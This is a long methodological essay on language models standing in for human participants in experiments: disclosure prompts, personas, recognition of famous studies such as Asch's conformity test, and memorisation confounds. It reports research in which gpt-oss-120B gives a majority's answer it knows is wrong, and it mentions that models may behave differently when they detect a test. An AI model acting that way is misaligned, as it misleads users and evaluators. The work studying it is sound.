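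In another test, they used data from a panel whose members had answered the same pricing questions and taken a series of psychological tests. They gave the model more and more of this personal information and measured the mean absolute error, the average gap between the model's purchase probability and the human one for each product and price. With 14 demographic details, the error was 0.225 (22.5 percentage points). Adding a score for how readily the person spends money reduced it to 0.097. The error then rose as they added measures of risk aversion, financial literacy, numeracy and other traits, reaching 0.203 with 25 details. With all 30, it was 0.193.

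This pattern is consistent with focalism, but Gui and Toubia report adding the details in only one order, so we can't tell whether the model had too many details or just some unhelpful ones. The spending score is directly relevant to buying groceries, while a measure of environmental attitudes is less so. Lin and colleagues found that details closely related to the condition and the outcome reduced the bias, while less relevant ones helped inconsistently and sometimes made it worse. When a trait is missing, they let the model fill it in under both conditions, then pick one of its answers at random and write it into the persona for both. This keeps the trait fixed without the researcher inventing a value.

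Extra detail can also obscure what the researcher is varying. Gui and Toubia imagine a customer who has read an article about sugar and health and then sees regular Coke at $4.99, with a soda tax. The researcher might be testing the effect of the price, the article or the sugar content, and the prompt doesn't specify which.

### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to disclose the design. They tell the model that a customer is taking a survey in which the price is random, with every value between a stated minimum and maximum equally likely. They also tell it that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation. The model then has a reason not to treat the price as a clue to anything else.

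For gpt-4o-mini, disclosure reduced the error from 0.532 to 0.397. Across the GPT models tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, it reduced the error by between 1% and over 60%. The improvement for gpt-4o-mini is substantial, but the blind prompt did worse than guessing a 50% purchase probability for every product at every price. That guess would give an error of at most 0.5, because no probability is further than that from one half. Even with disclosure, the predictions were off by about 40 percentage points on average.

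They also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on people's survey answers. They trained it on three groups of products and tested it on a fourth, for example on household supplies after training on food and drink. In another version, they added 10,000 records of Amazon purchases to the training data. These records don't include cases where someone decided not to buy, so they can't show how price affects that decision. The table gives the errors.

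| Further training | Blind test prompt | Disclosed test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, blind prompts | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, disclosed prompts | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, blind prompts | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, disclosed prompts | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Training on human answers reduced the error far more than disclosure did. With survey data alone, disclosure in both training and testing reduced the error from 0.134 to 0.113. Disclosure made a larger difference when the training data included the Amazon records. Gui and Toubia think it helps the model draw on the experimental data and discount the rest. A simpler possibility is that the disclosed wording acted as a label separating the survey examples from the Amazon examples, which had the same system prompt as the blind survey examples. But a label can't explain the error of 0.126 in the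 fourth row, because that model was trained without the disclosed wording.

Every error in the table is higher than the 0.097 that Gui and Toubia obtained by adding a spending score to a persona. That figure comes from a different group of people, so it doesn't prove that a well-chosen detail works better than disclosure. They report no test of both remedies on the same people.

### Other differences between the two prompts

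The blind prompt gives the model the role of a customer, while the disclosed prompt gives it the role of an expert in predicting customer behaviour. The disclosed prompt therefore reveals the randomisation and also changes the task from making a choice to forecasting someone else's. Gui and Toubia report no version that reveals the design to a simulated customer, and none that asks an expert for a forecast without revealing it, so their comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from disclosure.

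Changing a model's role can by itself have a large effect on its answers. Yang (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 to predict whether people would repay their loans. When the model played the borrower, it predicted that 1.7% would default. When it played an expert in credit risk, with the same information about the borrower and the loan, it predicted 36.1%. About 12% actually defaulted. The model was slightly better at telling good loans from bad ones in the expert role, but no better at predicting the lender's return.

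Newer models also do better at forecasting than at playing participants. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 30 tasks based on well-known social experiments. The models either predicted the direction of an effect or played the participants. Each score was the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 as a forecaster and 0.453 as a group of participants, and the other seven also did better as forecasters. Most of these tasks involve participants who react to one another, which a grocery survey doesn't, so the gap could be smaller for a single purchase. The gap almost disappeared in the social psychology tasks. Rephrasing the instruction that assigned the role moved GLM-5.3's score as a participant between 0.220 and 0.593, so two prompts that seem to assign the same role may not be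 equivalent.

The disclosed prompt also lets a model work out the product's regular price. The stated range runs from zero to twice the regular price, so the regular price is the midpoint. A model could use this to judge whether $5 is cheap for the product without understanding randomisation. The blind prompt doesn't give the range.

Finally, the error that Gui and Toubia report measures how close the model's purchase probabilities are to people's, and a model can get closer without responding to price more as people do. For example, if it buys too rarely at every price, adding 10 percentage points to each probability reduces the error but leaves the effect of price unchanged. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li, 2026) compared three models with 59,508 people in 62 countries and found only a weak correlation between how realistic the models'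 answers were and how accurately they estimated treatment effects. Choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers could even make the estimated effects less accurate.

### The number 9 and the number 221

Hiding the comparison can also distort people's answers. In *How to Show That 9 > 221*, Birnbaum (1999) asked one group to rate the size of 9 on a scale from 1 to 10, and another group to rate 221. The average rating was higher for 9. Birnbaum suggested that the groups used different standards of comparison, because 9 makes people think of single-digit numbers, among which it is large, while 221 makes them think of three-digit numbers, among which it is small.

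Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) found in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* that this particular result is due to the rating scale. They reproduced it on the original scale, with average ratings of 6.10 for 9 and 4.51 for 221, but more than half the people who saw a 9 had answered "9". People rated 221 larger than 9 on a slider without numbers (3.79 against 2.61) and on a scale from 1 to 1,000.

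Birnbaum's general warning still holds, however. Leong and colleagues found that people using the slider rated 9 as larger than 009, presumably because the zeros suggest a comparison with three-digit numbers. People also rated −2 as larger than 2. They wouldn't make either mistake if they saw the two numbers side by side.

Ratings of negligence may have the same problem. A juror who reads that 90% of cyclists use lights may compare the unlit cyclist with careful people, while a juror who reads 10% may compare him with careless ones. A higher rating from the first juror could then mean that the cyclist is unusually careless for his town, not that he deserves more blame. Showing each juror both versions would give them a common standard, but would also let them adjust one rating to fit the other. Leong and colleagues found a simpler fault, which researchers can at least check for. A model that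 reads "90%" might give a rating near 9 on a scale from 0 to 10 because of the number itself, and repeating the experiment with a different scale would show whether this matters.

### Studying the model or simulating people

Whether the model's assumptions count as an error depends on what the researcher wants to know. *PriceBench* (2026) measures how strongly language models that make bookings respond to price, and found a more than tenfold difference between GPT-5.4 and one of the Qwen3 models. If a model turns down a cheap offer because it infers that the quality is poor, it may do the same for a paying customer. A seller wants to know this, so the inference is part of the response under study, and holding quality fixed would hide it.

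If the model stands in for people, the same inference is a bias unless people make it too. Gui and Toubia want to forecast human demand, so their objection applies fully to their own use of models. It also applies to Arbel's use of a model to estimate what ordinary people consider reasonable. It would matter less to someone studying how a particular model judges the cases users bring to it, provided the test cases left out the same details as the real ones.

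This reply has a limit, because researchers often want to explain a model's response as well as measure it. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) treats the filling in of background details as a threat to causal claims about models generally. Suppose changing 10% to 90% raises the model's rating of the cyclist by 2 points. The researcher can safely say that the new wording raised the rating. Saying that the model is sensitive to custom is a stronger claim, since the model may have inferred that a town with so many lights requires them by law. Stating the law in both versions would help separate these explanations, but it risks drawing too much attention to the law.

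### Newer models and a fairer test

Some later work supports disclosure. In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) repeated the demand task with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Explicitly describing the experimental design was enough to bring the models' behaviour into line with people's. In two more complex games, where players had to anticipate others' choices, the models also needed guidance on how to reason. Kong and colleagues use models as simulated subjects, which suggests that disclosure can help even when the model still answers as a subject rather than as an outside expert.

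A blind prompt doesn't always fail. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared models with 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines, either with or without a credibility label from an AI system. Each prompt contained a persona and a single condition. After allowing for the other factors in the analysis, the label accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings and 0.2% in GPT-5.2's. For Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, the figure was 16.8%. GPT-5.2 may have done well partly because a model can infer much less about a reader from a label than about a shop from a price.

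A blind prompt about prices does not always produce an inverted U. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), the share of simulated shoppers who chose Pampers mostly fell as the price rose, with small increases at prices of 35 and 40. These shoppers had come to buy nappies and were choosing between brands, so the prompt specified some details that Gui and Toubia's prompt left open.

A researcher could separate the effect of disclosure from that of the change of role by running four prompts on the original 40 products. The model would answer as either a customer or an expert, and the prompt would either disclose the randomisation or not. With 50 draws for each product and price, this takes 88,000 sessions. If the expert did equally well without disclosure, the change of role would explain the improvement. If disclosure helped the customer as much as it helped the expert, the role would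 matter little. All four prompts should state the regular price, so that the ones with disclosure don't gain an advantage by revealing that price. The researcher should compare the effects of price as well as the purchase probabilities, and ask about the last price paid in separate sessions to see whether disclosure stops the model from changing its assumptions.

Disclosure reveals to the model which factor the researcher is studying, so it may bring back demand effects. Groceries are a poor test of this, because a model that simply followed the textbook rule that people buy less when prices rise would look more human. Negligence would be a better test, because Jaeger's participants hardly reacted to the cost of a precaution, while Arbel's models reacted strongly. A researcher could write new negligence cases, put them to people, and then give them to models with and without a statement that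 the cost is random. The models' response to cost should shrink towards the human one if disclosure mainly corrects false assumptions, and grow if it mainly leads them to assume that cost ought to matter.

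## The case that every session can recognise the experiment

Arbel disagrees with Gui and Toubia about how much a prompt should reveal. Bose raises a difficulty for both positions: a model may have learned about the experiment before it receives any prompt. Running separate sessions doesn't help, because they all use the same weights and so share anything the model has learned about the experiment.

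Models have learned a lot about psychological tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) covers 21 models and four widely used questionnaires. The models could recall the questions accurately, had learned the scoring rules and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. This doesn't show that they use the knowledge when nobody asks for a particular score.

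A model that goes along with an obviously wrong group may give weight to what other people say in any situation, or it may recognise the famous conformity experiment and behave as the subjects did. It may also simply reproduce the published figures. Bose built PsyAgentBench, a set of experiments, to distinguish between these explanations.

### The twelve versions of each task

PsyAgentBench varies three features of the prompt, including whether it names the experiment. In the named condition, the system prompt identifies the task as, for example, a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. In the unnamed condition, the prompt presents the same task as a routine exercise. An effect that appears only in the named condition depends on telling the model what the study is about.

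Experimenters can also vary the content by giving the model either the textbook task or a novel version with the same structure. For the novel versions, Bose replaced lines with strings of symbols, real quantities with facts about invented commodities, and a disease outbreak with a fictional logistics failure. If an effect shrinks on the novel version, the model may have relied on familiar wording or details.

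The last factor is the persona. The model gets either no persona or a one-sentence description of it as agreeable ("warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly") or as sceptical and comfortable with disagreement. Two labels, two kinds of content and three persona settings make twelve combinations. In the main tasks, each combination produced between 120 and 160 usable answers. The full dataset has 41,904 model calls.

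Researchers already compare familiar and unfamiliar wording in tests of knowledge. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), rewording exam questions lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The models had presumably relied on the familiar wording for some of their correct answers. The comparison is harder to interpret in psychology experiments because new content can change which answer is sensible, whereas a reworded exam question keeps the same correct answer.

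### Conformity to a wrong majority

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked subjects which of three lines matched a reference line. Before each subject answered, several people secretly working with Asch all named the same wrong line. Subjects gave the group's answer about a third of the time, although the right one was easy to see. In Bose's version, five scripted participants write the wrong answer into a transcript before the model answers.

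The table shows how often each model gave the group's wrong answer. The largest of the three, gpt-oss-120B, is an open model from OpenAI.

| Model | Unnamed, either version | Named, textbook | Named, novel | Named and agreeable, textbook | Named and agreeable, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0–0.9% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 46.2% | 3.8% |
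| gpt-oss-120B | 0.0% | 83.3% | 39.2% | 96.7% | 85.8% |

Without the name, gpt-oss-120B never followed the group. With the name, it did so in 83.3% of the textbook trials, far more often than people do. In these trials it stated the correct answer and then chose the group's, so it hadn't misjudged the lines. In one answer, it wrote that it was following the consensus even though the correct line was 15 units long. Bose notes that such an explanation is also generated text and may not reveal the actual cause.

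Naming the experiment made no difference by itself to either Llama model. Both conformed more when the prompt also described them as agreeable, but Bose tabulates results for that persona only when the prompt named the experiment, so we can't tell how much of the 46.2% for Llama 3.3 70B depended on the name. The evidence that naming the experiment creates conformity therefore comes mainly from one model.

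The novel version reduced conformity in Llama 3.3 70B from 46.2% to 3.8%, as one would expect if the model had been recalling the textbook experiment. The symbols were harder for the Llama models than for gpt-oss-120B, with error rates of up to 10% when they answered alone, but that difference is too small to explain a fall of more than 42 points.

With the same persona, gpt-oss-120B's rate fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%, which Bose takes as a sign of a more general mechanism. But without the persona, its rate fell by more than half, from 83.3% to 39.2%. The agreeable persona tells the model to value group harmony, which is close to an instruction to conform and could have kept the rate high whatever the content.

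A persona can override the experimental treatment, as it did in another of Bose's tasks. A scripted participant asked the model for a burdensome favour. In some sessions, the participant had already done the model a favour. The agreeable persona agreed every time and the sceptical one almost never did, whether or not the participant had helped first. Arbel's personas also included a temperament, such as "warm" or "steady". A researcher who adds such details to get more human variety could easily include one that answers the question under study.

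### Anchoring, framing and sunk cost

Bose ran the other tasks only on gpt-oss-120B. The next table gives three of the results without a persona, alongside approximate human effects Bose took from earlier research.

| Effect | People | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, novel | Named, textbook | Named, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 0.000 | 1.010 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.787 |
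| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to shift toward a suggested number. Suppose researchers ask some people whether a river is longer than 100 km and others whether it is longer than 500 km. The two groups then give median estimates of 200 km and 400 km. The anchoring index is the difference between the median estimates divided by the difference between the suggested numbers, here 200/400 = 0.5. An index of 0 means the suggested numbers had no effect, and 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the suggested numbers did.

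When gpt-oss-120B knew the fact, its index was 0 with every combination of label and persona. On invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01. If the model had been repeating a famous result from memory, the textbook questions should have shown the larger effect. Bose's other explanation is more convincing. Nobody can know the price of a commodity that doesn't exist, so it is arguably rational to use the suggested number, which is the only information available. People show an intermediate pattern, in which a suggested number influences them even when they know something about the answer. Testing a model for this pattern would require questions on which it has partial knowledge.

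This result complicates the advice to replace familiar cases with invented ones. A negligence case about an invented machine would prevent the model from recalling Jaeger's vignettes, but it would also leave the model with little to go on except the stated percentage. If common practice then had a larger effect, the cause could be the model's ignorance about the machine. New cases would be safer if they used familiar objects in unfamiliar circumstances, so that the model still had ordinary knowledge of the risk.

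Framing is the effect of describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses. In the textbook problem, a disease threatens 600 people, and one programme will certainly save 200 of them, which means 400 will certainly die. The alternative is a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. People tend to prefer the certain option when the problem mentions lives saved and the gamble when it mentions deaths. Bose measures framing as the share who choose the certain option in the lives-saved version minus the share who choose it in the deaths version. In the named textbook condition, the shares were 99.4% and 37.5%, a difference of 0.619.

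Without the name, the model chose the certain option almost every time under both descriptions. Framing may have had no influence, or the model's preference for certainty may have been too strong for a weak influence to show. A less attractive certain option would help distinguish these possibilities.

The named effect was larger on the novel problem, at 0.787. This is evidence against the narrow theory that the model was reproducing the published percentages, because it should have done that best with the published problem. The model may still have learned that subjects in framing experiments react differently to gains and losses, and applied this to new content. Bose used only one problem of each kind, so the increase could be due to the particular stories. The sceptical persona reversed the named effect to −0.319 on the textbook problem and −0.456 on the novel one.

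Sunk cost is the tendency to continue with a failing project because of what has already gone into it. Bose found almost no such tendency in any of the twelve combinations, with no difference larger than 0.019. But the stories described continuing as having poor prospects and abandoning the project as more cost-effective. These descriptions largely revealed the answer, so the experiment shows that the model could ignore past spending when the prompt made the better choice plain. A project with uncertain prospects would be a harder test.

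### What naming the experiment might do

Bose calls the dependence on a name "paradigm-label gating" but does not equate it with recognition. The name could activate a learned script for how subjects in that experiment behave. It could also work as an instruction, since the label "Asch conformity experiment" contains the word "conformity". Or the model may behave differently whenever there are signs that it is being tested.

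The simplest version of the script theory does not easily explain the results for sunk cost and for anchoring on known facts, because both effects are famous and naming the experiment produced neither. The wording of the label may be the reason, since "conformity experiment" names a behaviour that the model can produce, while "study on anchoring bias" names an error that it might avoid. This is speculative, but easy to test by removing the word "bias".

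Bose has also proposed, but not yet run, a test in which the prompt gives the experiment the wrong name. For example, the prompt could call the line task a framing experiment. If the model still followed the group, merely mentioning a psychology study would be enough to change its behaviour. If the model stopped conforming, the particular name would matter, and the researcher would then have to find out whether it works as a script or as an instruction. One way is to compare "Solomon Asch's line experiment", which leaves out the word "conformity", with "a study of conformity", which leaves out Asch.

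People also sometimes follow wrong labels. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Some were told to look for paraphrases instead and got no feedback on their answers, and they looked for paraphrases. Participants given a plainly irrelevant instruction worked out that it was irrelevant and did well anyway. A wrong name in Bose's test should therefore be plausible for the task, because a model might ignore an absurd one for reasons unrelated to recognition.

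### Whether an unnamed experiment is recognisable

A blind prompt doesn't name the experiment, so Bose's unnamed results are encouraging for researchers who use one. Conformity was absent or nearly absent in all three models, even though the unnamed textbook version still contained the lines and the unanimous group. Framing was close to zero in the one model that did the task. But Bose didn't test whether stronger hints would produce conformity, such as describing the task as a study of visual perception, which is what Asch told his subjects.

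One test for such hints is to change a single famous detail. In the "Linda problem", people read a description of a politically active woman and tend to judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) proposes showing models a worked example of this problem with either Linda or Bob as the name. The logic is the same in both, so a model that does better with Linda is probably responding to the famous name.

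Other researchers have found conformity in fresh sessions without naming the experiment. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, gave six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sentences with a missing word and four words to choose from. They asked each question 100 times in new sessions, and then again with a list of other "participants" who had all chosen the same word. In one sentence, a student can't shake a certain feeling when she sees trigonometry in her exam. GPT-6 Sol always preferred "dread" to "anxiety" when it answered alone but chose "anxiety" in 96% of sessions after five participants had done so. It never chose "excitement", however many participants had chosen it.

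The other models behaved similarly. When ten participants chose a word that the model also often produced itself, that word's share of the model's answers rose by 49 percentage points on average. The rise was 30 points for a close synonym that the model hadn't produced, and zero for a word with a clearly different meaning. This agrees with Bose's result for plainly wrong answers, but shows that conformity can be large without the experiment being named when several answers are defensible. It is also evidence against recognition as the cause. Asch's experiment is famous because people accepted a plainly wrong answer, so a model imitating them should have accepted "excitement" too. The models seem instead to have treated the participants' choices as evidence about which word fits best.

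Even on Asch's own task, whether models show unnamed conformity depends on the set-up. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested twelve open models on nine tasks, counting only questions that the model had answered correctly alone. After seven participants gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time on average. On a text version of the line task, five models exceeded 32%, the human rate in Asch's experiment. They were the only five with 8 billion weights or fewer, so they include Llama 3.1 8B, which never conformed on Bose's textbook lines when it had no persona.

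The difficulty of the task may explain the difference. Soffer and colleagues drew the lines as rows of equals signs, and models with 7 to 14 billion weights chose correctly only 70% of the time when answering alone. Bose's example of a line of "15 units" suggests that Bose's models could compare numbers. Soffer and colleagues also found that each model tended to conform most on the tasks that models find hardest, so Bose's result of zero may apply only to easy questions.

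The prompt for the line task mentioned a visual perception study, which could have been enough to suggest Asch's experiment. But another result makes it less likely that the models were acting it out. When one other person gave the right answer in Asch's experiment, conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5%. A single correct participant made no significant difference to the models' average across the nine tasks, which went from 13.3% to 14.1%. A model following the full textbook account should have conformed less, although the models might have learned the main result without this detail.

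*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested recognition more directly, by giving models the materials of published experiments on everyday reasoning and asking for the title of the source paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, naming 29 of 175 titles correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 named 5. A model's success at recalling the title did not significantly predict how closely its answers matched people's. The correlations were slightly positive for all three models tested, at 0.10 to 0.12, so a weak influence is still possible. A model can also remember a finding without its title. Most of these experiments are much less famous than Asch's, so the result is more reassuring for recent, specialised studies such as Jaeger's than for the classics in Bose's set.

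Hoq and Weninger describe replications by Cui and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects from dozens of published psychology experiments. It also produced significant effects in some cases where the original researchers had found none. Recall of the published results can't explain these extra effects, just as it couldn't explain why Arbel's models responded to the cost of a precaution, so it fails as a general explanation. But the extra effects don't prove that the model has a real sensitivity of its own. Wu and colleagues found that repeated answers from one model vary very little, and with so little variation even a trivial difference between two prompts can be statistically significant.

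## Whether subtracting two conditions cancels a memorised answer

Arbel compares differences between conditions partly because he expects anything the model remembers to affect both conditions equally. A short equation shows what this assumes. Suppose a model's rating of the unlit cyclist is

Y = m + s·t,

where m is a baseline that the model learned in training, s is its sensitivity to custom, and t is 0 in the 10% condition and 1 in the 90% condition. The average rating is m in the 10% condition and m + s in the 90% condition, so subtracting one from the other leaves s. With m = 5 and s = 2, the ratings are 5 and 7. If the model had read harsher court decisions and m were 7, the ratings would be 7 and 9, but the difference would still be 2.

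Subtracting one condition's rating from the other's cancels the effect of memory if memory adds the same amount to both ratings and the scale has room for the total. A general lesson, such as that careless cyclists deserve blame, could plausibly raise both ratings equally. But a model that recalls a specific answer may give that answer instead of judging the case.

### Recall that replaces judgement

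Suppose the model's own judgement would be 4 in the 10% condition and 6 in the 90% condition, a true effect of 2. The model has also read a well-known discussion that gives the cyclist an 8, and it repeats the 8 in some sessions. If 60% of sessions do this in both conditions, the averages are

0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4 and 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2.

The apparent effect is 0.8. Subtraction removes the memorised 8 because it has the same weight in both averages, but the model judged the case in only 40% of the sessions, so only 40% of the true effect remains. A researcher who cares only about the direction of the effect, as Arbel mostly does, would still reach the right conclusion, but one comparing two models could wrongly conclude that the model that recalls the answer more often is less influenced by custom.

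Unequal recall distorts the difference between conditions more than equal recall does. A prompt is more likely to trigger recall if it resembles the stored text, and the well-known discussion might concern a town where hardly anyone uses lights, as in the 10% condition. If 60% of sessions in that condition repeat the memorised 8, and no session in the 90% condition does, the averages would be 6.4 and 6.0. The model would then seem to judge the cyclist more leniently when lights are common, although its own judgement is harsher in that case.

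| Sessions that recall the 8 | Average at 10% | Average at 90% | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 60% in both conditions | 6.4 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| 60% in the 10% condition only | 6.4 | 6.0 | −0.4 |
| 60% in the 90% condition only | 4.0 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| All | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |

In general, if J is the model's own judgement, R the recalled answer and p the share of sessions that recall it, the apparent effect between conditions A and B is

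(1 − p_B)·J_B − (1 − p_A)·J_A + (p_B − p_A)·R.

The recalled answer drops out only when p_A equals p_B, and even then the true effect shrinks by the factor 1 − p.

Researchers can sometimes detect this by checking individual ratings as well as averages. In the example with equal recall, 60% of the ratings in each condition would be exactly 8, and the rest would be 4 in one condition and 6 in the other. But a model can also blend memory and judgement in a single answer. If memory raised every rating to a 6 or a 7, there would be no separate cluster of recalled answers.

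### Recall of the result itself

Subtraction doesn't cancel a memorised answer if the model has memorised a different one for each condition. A model that recalled Jaeger's average for the right condition in each session would reproduce his whole effect without judging anything. Even a vague memory of his finding could raise the ratings in one condition but not the other. In the first equation, m would then have two values, m_A and m_B, and the difference would be s + (m_B − m_A). An experiment that measures only this difference can't separate s from m_B − m_A.

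Even if memory adds the same amount to both ratings, subtraction can understate the effect near the end of the scale. In the earlier example, the judgements were 4 and 6. If memory adds 4 points to each, the ratings are 8 and 10, and the difference is still 2. If it adds 5, they should be 9 and 11, but the scale stops at 10, so the difference falls to 1. If it adds 6 or more, both ratings are 10 and the difference is 0. Arbel's consent experiment came close to this problem without personas, because most ratings of how much the lie about points mattered were already at the maximum.

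### Experiments the models could have read

Published experiments can't easily show which kind of recall occurs, or whether any does. Cui and colleagues' replications with GPT-4 are a very large test of this type, and later papers cite different figures for them. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, report that GPT-4 reproduced 76.0% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments. *The AI interviewer* gives the same figures and adds that GPT-4 reproduced 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Hoq and Weninger cite the 2024 and 2025 versions of the work together and give ranges of 73% to 81% for main effects and 46% to 63% for interactions. The figures are compatible, because 76% and 47% fall inside those ranges.

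The negligence experiment would show an interaction if custom mattered more when the precaution was cheap. A model that had imperfectly memorised the literature might well do worse on interactions than on main effects, since abstracts and textbooks tend to present main effects first. But interactions are often harder to detect in people too, so a model trained on none of the studies could also do worse on them.

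*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports about 78% accuracy in predicting 276 field experiments from the economics literature, which a model could also have read. *Large Language Models: An Applied Econometric Framework* (2024) argues that published experiments are probably in the training data, so the important question is whether models can simulate behaviour in entirely new designs.

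A model could match newly collected human data by remembering old findings, if the experiment is old and the new results agree with the published ones. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) compared several models with people on nine experiments about business decisions, such as how much stock to order when demand is uncertain. The human data came from a large replication project that reported in 2023, but the original papers were from 2000 to 2016, and the replications agreed with them.

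The models often reproduced the direction and statistical significance of the effects, but the spread and shape of their answers differed from people's. This pattern could come from a model that had learned a paper's conclusion and not its data, or from one with a real but unusually uniform tendency, so it doesn't show whether the models had memorised the results.

### Experiments the models could not have read

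The best-known attempt to exclude memory is a working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects, and used GPT-4 to simulate how such samples would respond to the materials. The predicted effects correlated with the actual effects at 0.85. For unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data, the correlation was 0.90, so GPT-4 could predict effects well without having the results in its training data. The higher figure doesn't mean that memory makes predictions worse, because the two sets contain different experiments.

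An updated version appeared in *Nature* in July 2026 as *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*. It covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and estimates each effect by comparing simulated answers across conditions, as Arbel does. The correlations stayed high for studies that were still unpublished and not publicly posted when the model's training data ended. They were lower for 606 effects from 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many treatments at once), but still comparable to those for experts' pooled forecasts.

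The predicted effects were systematically too large, by a factor of about two according to Bickley, an economist who reviewed the study. The correlation doesn't reflect this, because it would be a perfect 1 even if three treatments changed an answer by 1, 2 and 4 points and the model predicted 2, 4 and 8. The exaggeration is some evidence against simple recall, because a model that copied the published averages would reproduce the published effects, and one that recalled a single answer in both conditions would predict smaller effects.

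Human forecasters also overestimate effects, as taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* points out in its report on the study, and they can be about as accurate as GPT-4. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4's forecasts for a large experiment on emotions and gender correlated at 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts. People can evidently predict results well from general knowledge, without having seen them. GPT-4 may do the same, but its general knowledge includes decades of published social science. Anyone who has read earlier experiments on whether a message from one's own party is persuasive could probably predict the result of a new one.

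More recent work is less favourable to simulated answers, but it measures something else. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6's simulated answers with three surveys of American adults from January to April 2026. Some questions were about very recent events, including military action in Venezuela and Iran. Each person in the analysis had an AI counterpart with the same characteristics (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). The simulated results were off by 12 percentage points on average, and by 16 points for Republicans and people who lean Republican.

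Pew's surveys had no experimental conditions, so the errors are in levels, not in differences between conditions. They are compatible with GPT-4's success on differences, because equal errors in two conditions would cancel, but the surveys don't show whether the errors would be equal.

Another study, reported in TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* (2026), has an even stronger safeguard against memory. GPT-4 predicted the average answers to new personality questions before anyone had answered them, so it could not have recalled the results. Its predictions correlated with the actual averages at 0.71 and 0.85. These correlations again concern levels, though, and a model could do well by knowing which kinds of statement people usually agree with.

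Researchers sometimes use "unseen" in a weaker sense, to mean only that a study was left out of a model's extra training. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models further on individual answers from past experiments, then tested them on studies left out of this training. The data came from 210 openly available experiments with 400,491 participants. They report that their best model's predictions were 36% more closely aligned with the distribution of human answers in the left-out studies. This shows that the benefit of the extra training carries over to other studies. But the original training data of the underlying model, from the Qwen family, may have included descriptions of those studies.

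### Setting memory against the text

A different approach is to give the model information that contradicts what it may remember. Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, did this with 250 randomised cancer trials from seven major medical journals, dating from 2005 to 2023. Each trial had two groups and a single primary endpoint, the main outcome used to judge success. Of the 250 trials, 146 (58.4%) had met their endpoint.

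Windisch's team asked three models whether each trial had succeeded, and gave them five versions of the information: the title and abstract, the title alone, the digital object identifier (DOI, a string that identifies a paper) alone, and an abstract with the result reversed, either with or without the original DOI. The researchers changed as little as possible when reversing results. They had to edit the results and conclusions of every abstract, but the titles of only 13 trials.

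The table gives the share of correct answers. For the reversed abstracts, "correct" means the reversed result.

| Information given | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Reversed abstract | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Reversed abstract and original DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

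The models almost always followed the abstract, even when it contradicted the real trial. Including the original DOI made little difference. Its largest effect was on Gemini, which recognised the positive result in 92% of the 104 trials whose results had been reversed to positive, compared with 96% without the DOI, or about four more mistakes.

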